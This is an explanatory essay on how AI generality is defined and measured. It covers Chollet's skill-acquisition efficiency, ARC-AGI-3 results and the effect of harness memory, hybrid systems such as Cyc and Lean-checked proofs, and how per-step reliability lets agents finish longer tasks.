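The numbers are invented, but they follow the definitions. All three programs are equally useful to the shop, but only the second shows any intelligence in Chollet's sense. The engineer did the thinking for the first program, and Chollet writes that a program of this kind is no more intelligent than the ink and paper someone used to write down a proof.

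### How developers can buy skill

In Chollet's terms, the developers in the first and third rows "bought" the skill, with built-in knowledge in one case and with data in the other. Giving a learning system more of either can improve its performance on a task without making it better at handling unfamiliar situations.

Chollet's main example of using large amounts of data to reach high skill is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its release to the public, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. He concludes that using unlimited knowledge or data to reach superhuman skill at any game does not bring anyone closer to general AI.

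The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If its developers add 10,000 corrected facts, it will answer more questions correctly, but only because they supplied those facts. To show that it had become more intelligent, they would have to show that it now learns unfamiliar subjects from less material.

Reliability enters Chollet's definition in three places, with different effects. Skill is the average score over all possible test runs, so a more consistent system with the same average gets no higher score, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. Chollet notes that one could use the minimum instead of the average. An agent that scores 0.8 on every run would then still score 0.8, while one that scores 1 on most runs and 0 on the rest would drop to 0.

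Dependable *learning* does count. A system that reaches the required skill in only seven training runs out of ten gets about 70% of the credit of one that always reaches it. Chollet also treats robustness as the lowest of three grades of generalisation, below flexibility and general intelligence. An agent that has learned to handle "cancel my subscription" has generalised a little if it can then handle "end my plan", but not if its developers added the second phrase to a list.

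Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet also thinks that no intelligence is universal. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when the goal is the longest route, they do worse than a rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Human minds evolved to solve only some problems, so Chollet thinks generality only makes sense over a stated range of tasks, and he proposes the human range.

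Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. The definition is also hard to apply, because its terms rely on the same shortest programs that nobody can compute in general, and Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full would be impractical. He therefore recommends comparing systems on tests that require only knowledge everyone is born with.

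### Games without instructions

Chollet published the first such test, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, along with his definition. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released a much harder version of 135 small video games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a click. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment, work out what wins a level and plan how to do it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and their designers tried not to make them resemble existing games. Later levels usually combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

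Completing a level is not enough for full marks. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight. Each action gives the AI a bit of experience with the game, so the action count is a rough version of Chollet's denominator, though it leaves out whatever the system learned beforehand.

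At the launch, the foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games and that leading AI models scored below 1%. These figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two of the about ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, across the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the contrast "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis because it gives a striking result.

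The complaint about the slogan is fair, but the gap between people and models was real. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games under the formula used for the models. The best model in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on a harder set that the foundation keeps private. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models.

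The gap closed within months. The table shows scores on the private set with two kinds of harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness is the same for every model, while the adapted one uses features a company built to manage its own models' memory.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
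| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these scores come from ARC Prize's own results. The standard-harness scores for the two November models appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026).

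GPT-6 Astra also learned the games in few actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the adapted harness, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed each level, so it excludes those who got stuck. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. It had expected that an AI able to solve the games would still need far more trial and error than a person.

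### Memory and the two harnesses

A model's score can rise by more than 37 percentage points when only the harness changes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) largely explains why, using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasons privately before each move. The official harness discarded that reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from only the moves and some brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest messages.

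OpenAI changed one setting to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning from move to move, and another to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only about a sixth as much text. The model itself was the same, so at least part of its low score had come from forgetting what it had already worked out.

GPT-6 Astra's results support this, since keeping track of the game helped it more than extra reasoning about each move. With the standard harness, it scored 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none".

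The standard score is not necessarily a mistake. Astra could write notes to itself under the standard harness, but it sometimes failed to keep what it would need. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and that a common harness makes comparisons between companies fair. However, the people who played in the testing centre remembered their thoughts from one move to the next without any special arrangement, so the adapted harness is closer to their conditions in that respect.

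A more serious worry about harnesses is that a cleverly designed one can give the model the answer. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the score stayed at 0%. The improvement seems to have come from the designers' own knowledge of what such games require. The memory settings are different because they contain no strategy for playing, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products.

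Whether the adapted harness makes Astra more general therefore depends on whether one measures the model alone or the model with its memory. The model has learned nothing extra, but with the memory it can master games that it otherwise cannot. The memory only has to last for one game, however, and Hendrycks and colleagues would still ask whether the system remembers anything days later.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

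In April 2026, ARC Prize released its data on human players with the comment, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By September, Astra had overtaken the typical successful player. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI and had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games differ from much of life in that they have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect.

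Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers objected to the role of OpenAI's special harness in the 99.9% score. This objection has since weakened, because models from Google and Anthropic had also scored above 97% by mid-November. The result therefore does not depend on one company's software.

A better reason for caution is that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out part of Chollet's denominator. It counts the moves a model makes in a game but not the training it had before. A developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train a model on them, so that it had less to learn when it met a new one. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. The private games differ on purpose from the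 public ones, which makes such preparation harder but does not rule it out. A score of 100% therefore shows that a system can learn these games from very little play, but not how much training it needed beforehand to be able to do so.

### Learning from far less

Joscha Bach's complaint about systems that must first read the whole internet applies to this preparation. The system he described to Musser would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. By that standard, Astra's few moves per level matter less than the enormous amount of text it was trained on. The computing for its 99.9% run was also expensive, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses, and estimated that electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost less than a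 tenth of a cent.

Legg and Hutter would reject part of Bach's demand, because they would treat efficient use of computing power as a valuable engineering goal separate from intelligence. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They are closer to Bach on learning quickly from data, which they do count toward intelligence.

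Another objection is that the comparison with people overstates how efficiently people learn, because even a child who has read nothing starts with some knowledge. Chollet draws on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology according to which humans are born assuming that objects hold together and do not vanish, that some things act on purpose, that small numbers can be compared and added, and that space has an inside and an outside. He thinks these assumptions are why we can learn some things so fast. In his formula they belong in the denominator, as built-in knowledge, and counting them makes human learning look less efficient.

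Inborn knowledge probably doesn't close the gap, though. Chollet points out that evolution encodes information in genes very slowly, and only about features of the world that stay stable for a long time. Inborn knowledge is therefore unlikely to be vast, and humans share much of it with other primates. A language model's training text covers tax law, chess openings and organic chemistry, none of which an infant could have inherited.

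The objection does show that a system can have built-in knowledge and still be general. The engineer's email rules help with only one task in one shop, whereas the assumption that objects persist helps with almost anything a person or a robot might have to learn. Chollet therefore recommends building Core Knowledge into AI systems by hand, although the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a "bitter lesson" from the history of AI, that it is better to let machines learn even knowledge this basic.

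## Whether adding human knowledge to machine learning leads toward generality

Chollet would hand-code into AI only the assumptions that every infant seems to start with. Other researchers want to add much more, such as adult common sense, the laws of physics or the rules of a trade. They usually do so in a hybrid (or neurosymbolic) system, which joins a learned network to explicit rules, a knowledge base or a formal checker. Most expect hybrids to be more reliable, and some also think hybrids are the way to AGI. There is good evidence that hybrids are more reliable wherever people can write the rules down. The evidence that they lead to generality is weaker, and part of it depends on how broadly "hybrid" is defined.

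### Rules that hold for every case

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed the goal of "robust" artificial intelligence. A robust system would reliably apply what it knows to a wide range of problems and transfer what it learns in one setting to another, as people would expect an ordinary adult to do. Marcus thought this goal was more modest than AGI but a vital step toward it. Because his definition requires breadth as well as reliability, a system that met it would also be more general than the AI of 2020.

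He illustrates what was missing with a small experiment. He trained a neural network to copy four-digit binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. The network then copied other even numbers correctly, but when he gave it 1111, it typically answered 1110. Because none of its training examples ended in 1, it kept predicting a final 0, and adding more layers did not help. A person who sees the same few examples quickly concludes that the output always equals the input, and can copy odd numbers too.

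A programmer would write the rule as output = *x*, where *x* is a variable that can stand for any number, so the program works on numbers nobody has tried. Marcus argues that variables, and operations on them, are the only tools we know of that handle abstract knowledge reliably, so AI needs them alongside learning. This is the best part of his case, because the variable that makes the rule general enough to cover all numbers also makes it reliable on odd ones.

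Marcus also thinks AI needs knowledge about the world and an internal model of the current situation that it keeps up to date. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had no explicit version of either. When Marcus had it complete a passage in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, it gave the number of frogs as seventeen. He predicted that without structured internal models, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2".

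### Writing down common sense

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argue that a machine will not learn common sense from text alone, because people seldom write down what everybody knows. Millions of web pages answer related questions about cats, but hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe. When Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT whether Vladimir Putin believes cats can breathe, it answered incorrectly. They think somebody has to supply such facts, and Douglas Lenat had by then spent about four decades doing so in a project called Cyc.

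Cyc's staff studied ordinary sentences to find out what readers take for granted. In "Someone led the horse into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. Readers can tell which is meant only if they know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff turned each such fact into the most general rule that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads", and entered it in a formal language.

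Cyc can then chain the rules together. Given a description of someone watching their daughter's first steps, it can conclude that the person is probably smiling, because people love their children, are happy when someone they love achieves something, and smile when they are happy. It can print the whole chain as an explanation.

Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, starting with explanation. Others include drawing analogies, revising beliefs when new information arrives, and accurately judging what it does not know. They found the language models of 2023 weak on most of the list, and Cyc often too narrow and too slow, so they proposed combining the two. Cyc could check a chatbot's statements, or generate millions of common-sense sentences to train it on. The language model could translate English into Cyc's logic, although its translations would need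 correcting. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it wrongly represented the date as the thing doing the touching.

In February 2026, Chaudhri applied similar reasoning to AI's uneven abilities, connecting them to formal knowledge and crediting explicit rules for AI's success at Olympiad mathematics.

### What Cyc's own history suggests

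Some of Cyc's knowledge is extremely general. Cyc's staff would have needed about a hundred million statements like "a moose is not a mouse" to distinguish the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they pointed Cyc to the biological classification of species and added one rule, that two groups do not overlap unless one is part of the other.

Even so, the project took tens of millions of hand-written statements and about 2,000 person-years, and larger teams generally got less done. Cyc's reasoning was also less general than its knowledge. Lenat's team first looked for one fast method that could reason about anything Cyc could express, but came to think that it probably doesn't exist. Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one for quadratic equations and one for balancing chemical equations. The team kept a general theorem prover as a last resort until they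 noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. When they switched it off, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

When Cyc is too slow at a new job, its team asks human experts what shortcuts they use, and often writes a new reasoner based on the answers. Extending Cyc to a new field can therefore take new human work. This is an example of what Chollet describes as gaining skill through built-in knowledge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a magnificent experiment, but thought it showed above all that describing the world usefully takes more than logic.

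*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a response to Lenat and Marcus, is more sympathetic. It notes Cyc's lukewarm reception outside Lenat's company and suggests that this may be because Cyc is a closed system. If outsiders have had little chance to test Cyc, their lack of interest is weak evidence that its knowledge would be useless to a language model.

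### Four ways to add knowledge

Most researchers who add knowledge to machine learning work on something much narrower than common sense. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) surveys their methods and finds four places where the knowledge can enter.

| Where it enters | What the designers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add examples from a simulation | Simulated city streets in different weather, for a self-driving car |
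| Model structure | Build an assumption into the network | An image network that treats an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture |
| Training objective | Penalise the model for breaking a known rule | A law of physics |
| Check on the output | Discard or flag answers that break a known rule | A prediction that violates a physical limit |

Deng, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Machine Learning with Human Knowledge*, expect that adding human knowledge to machine learning will reduce how much data a system needs and make it more reliable. In one of their examples, a banking chatbot that has learned only from conversations might reveal account information without asking for a password. A hybrid design joins the chatbot's neural network to ordinary software, so experts can write the password requirement in as a rule.

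A penalty in the training objective takes a little more explanation. Training adjusts a model to make one number as small as possible, and designers can include broken rules in that number. In simplified form,

training objective = *a* × (errors on labelled examples) + *b* × (complexity of the model) + *c* × (violations of known rules)

A labelled example is one that someone has marked with the right answer. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each term matters. The last term needs no labels because it compares the model's output with a rule.

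### A network that learns from gravity

In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2016) used such a penalty to train a network to track the height of a thrown pillow. They filmed 65 throws (602 images) and gave the network no heights to learn from.

Gravity changes an object's speed at a constant rate. At ten frames a second, a pillow that rises 20 centimetres between two frames should rise only about 10 between the next two. If the network guesses heights of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3 metres, the guesses fit this pattern, but 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 do not, because the pillow would be speeding up as it rose. Stewart and Ermon took the network's guesses for five frames in a row, found the closest curve that gravity allows, and added up the differences between the guesses and the curve. Training then reduced these differences.

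On new images, the guesses of the network trained with a short equation had a 90.1% correlation with the true heights, so the two rose and fell together very closely. This was nearly as good as the 94.5% reached by a network trained on hundreds of hand-measured heights. Random guesses would have reached about 12%. Stewart and Ermon also consider the method more general because the same penalty can work on new sets of videos without anyone labelling them.

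This kind of generality extends only to objects in free fall. Stewart and Ermon next tried to track a man walking at a steady speed, and hoped they could just remove gravity from the penalty. But the network could then satisfy the rule by outputting the same position for every frame, whatever the image showed, and it always did. They had to add two more terms, one to reward varied positions and another to keep the positions within a fixed range.

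With these terms, the network reached a correlation of 95.4%, compared with 80.5% for a network trained on labels. There were only 11 recordings, and the network trained on labels had probably overfitted them. So hand-written knowledge can work better than labels when data are scarce. But knowledge of gravity didn't help the system with walking, and people had to supply the new knowledge.

Researchers are still extending the method. *Towards trajectory-unsupervised physics-informed neural solvers for molecular dynamics* (2026) introduces DINaMo, a network that learns how molecules move from the equations of motion without any example trajectories. Its designers also had to add several mechanisms, each for a different part of the problem, and none of that work would help with tracking a pillow.

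### Dependability in a factory

Hybrid projects usually have more modest goals than AGI. In November 2026, Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* described one for factories. A neural network will look for cracks and other defects in images of welds. The team will connect it to a knowledge graph of linked welding rules and standards. If the network detects porosity, for example, the system can follow the links to a likely cause, such as moving the electrode too fast, and suggest a change for the welder to check.

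Soundar Kumara, who leads the project, expects the design to adapt to other uses in manufacturing, but facts about one task will not transfer as easily. Knowing what makes a weld porous is little help in the team's other test case, rebalancing an assembly line at General Motors. The team offers engineers a tool whose advice they can understand and overrule.

SOLIR, a five-year project with $7.5 million from the US Department of Defense, is more theoretical. Ventsias (2026) reports that its researchers want a mathematical foundation for AI that both learns from data and reasons with structured knowledge. One of them, Soheil Feizi, hopes for systems that are "more reliable, efficient and transparent". The team will test its software on applications such as emergency response. Such a general theory could be useful in many fields, but each system would still need the concepts and rules for its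 own task.

### Proposing proofs and checking them

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for hybrids. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in its formal language by a person or an AI. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results, so if a language model proposes a false step, Lean rejects it.

A checker can make an unreliable model's results very reliable without improving the model itself. Suppose a model finds a correct proof on only 5% of its attempts. If it makes 100 independent attempts and Lean checks them all, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%, and Lean identifies any correct proofs.

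Developers can also use the checker during training by rewarding a model for proofs that pass. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems this way. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof's developers acknowledged that it had limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

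By 2026, AI was proving theorems that no person had proved. In September, OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean version, that settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, about 10,000 cooperating AI agents found it in under four days. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. ASCII's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か 167年来の超難問、数学史を揺るがす可能性* reports that it came with four pages of explanation and about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much code in a reasonable time, but the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof within a day.

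Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes its formal statement, not that the statement is the one people had in mind or that an accompanying paper makes the same argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by a team under Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the published paper. Hansen still thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's formal statement matched Mathlib's standard definition.

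In these results, human knowledge lets a machine check whether a proof is correct. People wrote the rules of logic into Lean and the definition of the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib, but they did not have to write a method for finding proofs.

A proof can also be correct without explaining anything, although explanation was the first item on Lenat and Marcus's list. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. The steps could all be checked, but James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from them.

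e15 reports that companies hope to use the same technique to guarantee that a chip or aircraft software behaves as its specification requires. That would extend the technique well beyond pure mathematics, but only to work for which someone can formally state what counts as correct. A lawyer's advice or a history essay has no such specification, so a checker can make an AI far more dependable at proofs without improving its legal advice.

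### Olympiad medals without formal rules

Chaudhri's explanation of Olympiad mathematics fits the 2024 result but not the 2025 one. In 2024, experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the systems then searched for proofs for two to three days. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe Google DeepMind's new approach as based "purely on natural language". They report that the system read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, up from 28 in 2024.

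An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35 that year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, it had no access to the internet, code or other tools. So by 2025 two companies' systems had reached the gold-medal standard without explicit rules or a formal checker working alongside the network.

Google DeepMind did give Gemini human knowledge in another form, through a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. This supports the view that expert help is useful, but hints in plain language are very different from formal rules.

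A different version of Chaudhri's explanation might still be right. Mathematics has unusually clear standards of correctness, and training by trial and error works best when right answers are easy to tell from wrong ones. The rules of mathematics could therefore explain why AI learned the subject so well, even if the finished system never uses them. AI's abilities would be uneven partly because some kinds of work are easier to check than others. But this explains where training works, and gives no particular reason to build more knowledge into the system.

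Luong and Lockhart still expect agents that combine fluent language with formally verified reasoning to be invaluable to scientists and engineers "on the path to AGI". Their result suggests that the learned part can supply much of the ability, and that the formal part matters most when someone needs to be certain of the answer.

### Puzzles that nobody can prepare for

A better test of generality is one where a system's designers cannot write down the rules beforehand. ARC-AGI-2, the second set of Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, comes close. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, and no two puzzles have the same rule.

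*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. AlexNot searches for a short set of instructions that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, keeping and varying the most promising candidates. Hand-written pattern detectors for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, at about $0.000035 each.

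Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won the previous year's ARC Prize contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the current contest's leaderboard. NVARC alone scored about 24% on hidden puzzles when it won in 2025, so the hand-built AlexNot probably contributed several points. The current leaderboard also uses hidden puzzles, so one cannot subtract 13.33 from 31.53 to find what NVARC added.

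This is some of the best evidence that built-in knowledge can help with unfamiliar problems. The detectors contain ideas that are useful for many puzzles, but no answers. Case and Danger also rediscovered equations from noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business, but they had to make a variant to do so. They also do not want the field to return to hand-built reasoning alone.

The strongest language models now do far better. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported. The comparison is lopsided, because AlexNot runs on cheap hardware in seconds, while Astra took an enormous training effort. On Chollet's definition, that training would count against Astra's score. But of the two approaches, only Astra's has produced a system that can solve most of these puzzles.

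### The bitter lesson

This fits Richard Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a field into AI, only to be overtaken by general methods that can use more computing power. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but it complicates a system and makes it harder to improve with more computing power. In a passage that Marcus quotes, Sutton concludes that the only thing that matters in the long run is "the leveraging of computation".

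AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from records of human experts' games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Deng and colleagues point out that learning from human games is much faster than self-play in the early stages, but AlphaGo Zero did not need those games to become the better player.

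Marcus replies that Sutton draws his examples from closed tasks, such as games and speech recognition, while common sense has to work in any situation that might come up. When an air filter failed to fit on the Apollo 13 spacecraft, engineers had to improvise a repair from what was on board, and self-play could not have prepared them for that. This objection was strong in 2020 but is weaker now, because conversation is also open-ended and language models have improved at it enormously since GPT-2.

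Marcus's prediction about GPT-2 has held up poorly for a similar reason. GPT-2 could not keep count of a few frogs, but OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model sustained a mathematical argument for hours without symbolic tools. The newer model may have formed internal models of the kind Marcus thought necessary. If so, it learned them in training, and Marcus was right that AI needs such models but wrong to doubt that more data and better training would produce them.

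AlphaGo Zero is also weaker evidence against hybrids than it first seems, because like AlphaGo it used a tree search, an explicit procedure that works through possible moves and replies. Marcus calls AlphaGo a hybrid because it combines such a search with learned networks, and he notes that the networks play worse by themselves. But search also fits Sutton's view, since he names it alongside learning as one of the two general methods that make good use of more computing. AlphaGo Zero did without human knowledge of how to play Go well, but Marcus and Sutton can agree that it needed a search procedure that people had written.

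### When everything counts as a hybrid

Von Rueden and colleagues sensibly call a system "informed" only if its designers explicitly add knowledge that exists separately from the training data. Defenders of built-in knowledge can point out that Astra is full of human knowledge because it learned from text that people wrote, but that text is training data, and Sutton never objected to data. If learning from human text were enough, GPT-2 would also count, yet Marcus used it as his main example of a system that lacked explicit knowledge.

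The argument from tools is harder to dismiss. In *How o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI*, an essay cited by The Decoder, Marcus argues that leading models increasingly rely on symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, to get around the limits of a pure language model. A code interpreter performs explicit operations on variables, which is what he had said AI needed. He had already called Google Search and AlphaGo hybrids in 2020, so he did not stretch the term to fit the new models.

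Still, "hybrid" can be defined so broadly that it excludes nothing. Marcus notes that the same symbolic tools underlie virtually all software, including the programs that run neural networks. If any use of those tools makes a system a hybrid, then GPT-2 was a hybrid too. Every advance in AI would then support the case for hybrids, and no result could count against it.

One can test the claim by removing the explicit part of a system and seeing what is lost. AlphaGo plays worse without its tree search, and Alpöge's 17 million lines would have been nearly impossible to trust without Lean, so both systems are hybrids that rely on their explicit parts. The OpenAI model that earned gold-medal marks in 2025 had no tools to remove, so its success is evidence that a learned network can do this work alone. Hendrycks and colleagues apply a similar test when they switch off search before scoring a model's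 memory.

It also matters who supplied the knowledge. When a model writes a short program to solve a puzzle, the model works out the rules and the interpreter carries them out. People built the interpreter, but they put nothing about the puzzle into it. It is useful for almost any task that can be written as a program, while a rule about porous welds is useful mainly for welding. Tool use therefore supports Marcus's case for variables and operations much more than Lenat's case for writing down millions of facts.

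Testing Lenat's case would require a different experiment. Researchers could take two identical language models, give one of them hand-written common sense like Cyc's, and test both on subjects that the rule writers had never considered. If the model with the extra knowledge learned those subjects faster or made fewer mistakes in them, the knowledge would have made it more general. If it improved only on questions that the rules already covered, people would have to write new rules for each new subject, just as Stewart and Ermon had to start writing again when they moved from the pillow to the walking man.

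## The case that reliability gains extend what a system can do

An AI system can also take on new work without new rules by making fewer mistakes in steps it already knows how to do. An agent that books flights has to check the times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, apply any discount and choose a flight. One bad step can ruin the booking, so an agent that gets each step right more often can finish longer jobs. This is the main reason to think that reliability causes progress toward AGI. The effect can be very large, but only for jobs in which the agent can already do every step.

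### How small gains compound

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from an agent's step accuracy, *p*, the chance that it gets a single step right. They assume that *p* is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs a mistake, so one error spoils the job. The chance of getting two steps right is then *p* × *p*, and for a job of *t* steps,

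success rate = *p*^*t*

To find the longest job the agent can finish at a success rate *s*, set *p*^*t* equal to *s* and take the logarithm of both sides. This gives *t* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

longest job = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps

For a 50% chance of success, *s* is 0.5 and ln(*s*) is about −0.693. If step accuracy *p* is 99%, ln(*p*) is about −0.01005, and dividing the first logarithm by the second gives a task length of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the agent can manage about 693 steps.

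| Step accuracy | Longest job at 50% success | Longest job at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each row has a tenth of the errors of the row above, so the system can do a job about ten times as long. Someone who looked only at the first column would see gains of 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09, and might conclude that progress had almost stopped. Tests of short questions measure something close to the first column, which is why Sinha and colleagues think such tests give an illusion of diminishing returns.

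Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula is consistent with both the gloomy and the hopeful conclusion, depending on the step accuracy. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent would finish a 1,000-step job about 0.004% of the time, but at 99.99% it would finish about 90% of the time.

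### An experiment with running totals

To test models on long jobs, Sinha and colleagues separated carrying out a plan from making one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because they supplied each step and put the dictionary in the prompt, the model did not need to plan or to know anything beyond what it was given.

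They tested seven models from two families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would not have reached that point until about turn 69.

Larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones, even though the small models had all the knowledge they needed. This is surprising because people usually explain the advantage of large models by the knowledge they can store. One possible explanation is that a larger network does the same calculation along several internal routes, so an error in one matters less. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this by combining several answers from the same model, but that did not reproduce the benefit of size.

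### Errors that lead to more errors

Step accuracy also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the formula's first assumption. The growing length of the conversation or the models' own earlier mistakes might have caused the drop. To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers in the conversation record with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

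Both explanations were partly right. Models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the record contained no errors, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, length alone barely reduced accuracy, but errors in the record still did. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect of errors comes from training, because a model trained to continue a text in the likeliest way may follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

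Models that reason at length before they answer did not have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh without referring to their previous answers. Removing old turns from the record also helped the ordinary models. Telling them to check their own answers only partly fixed the problem.

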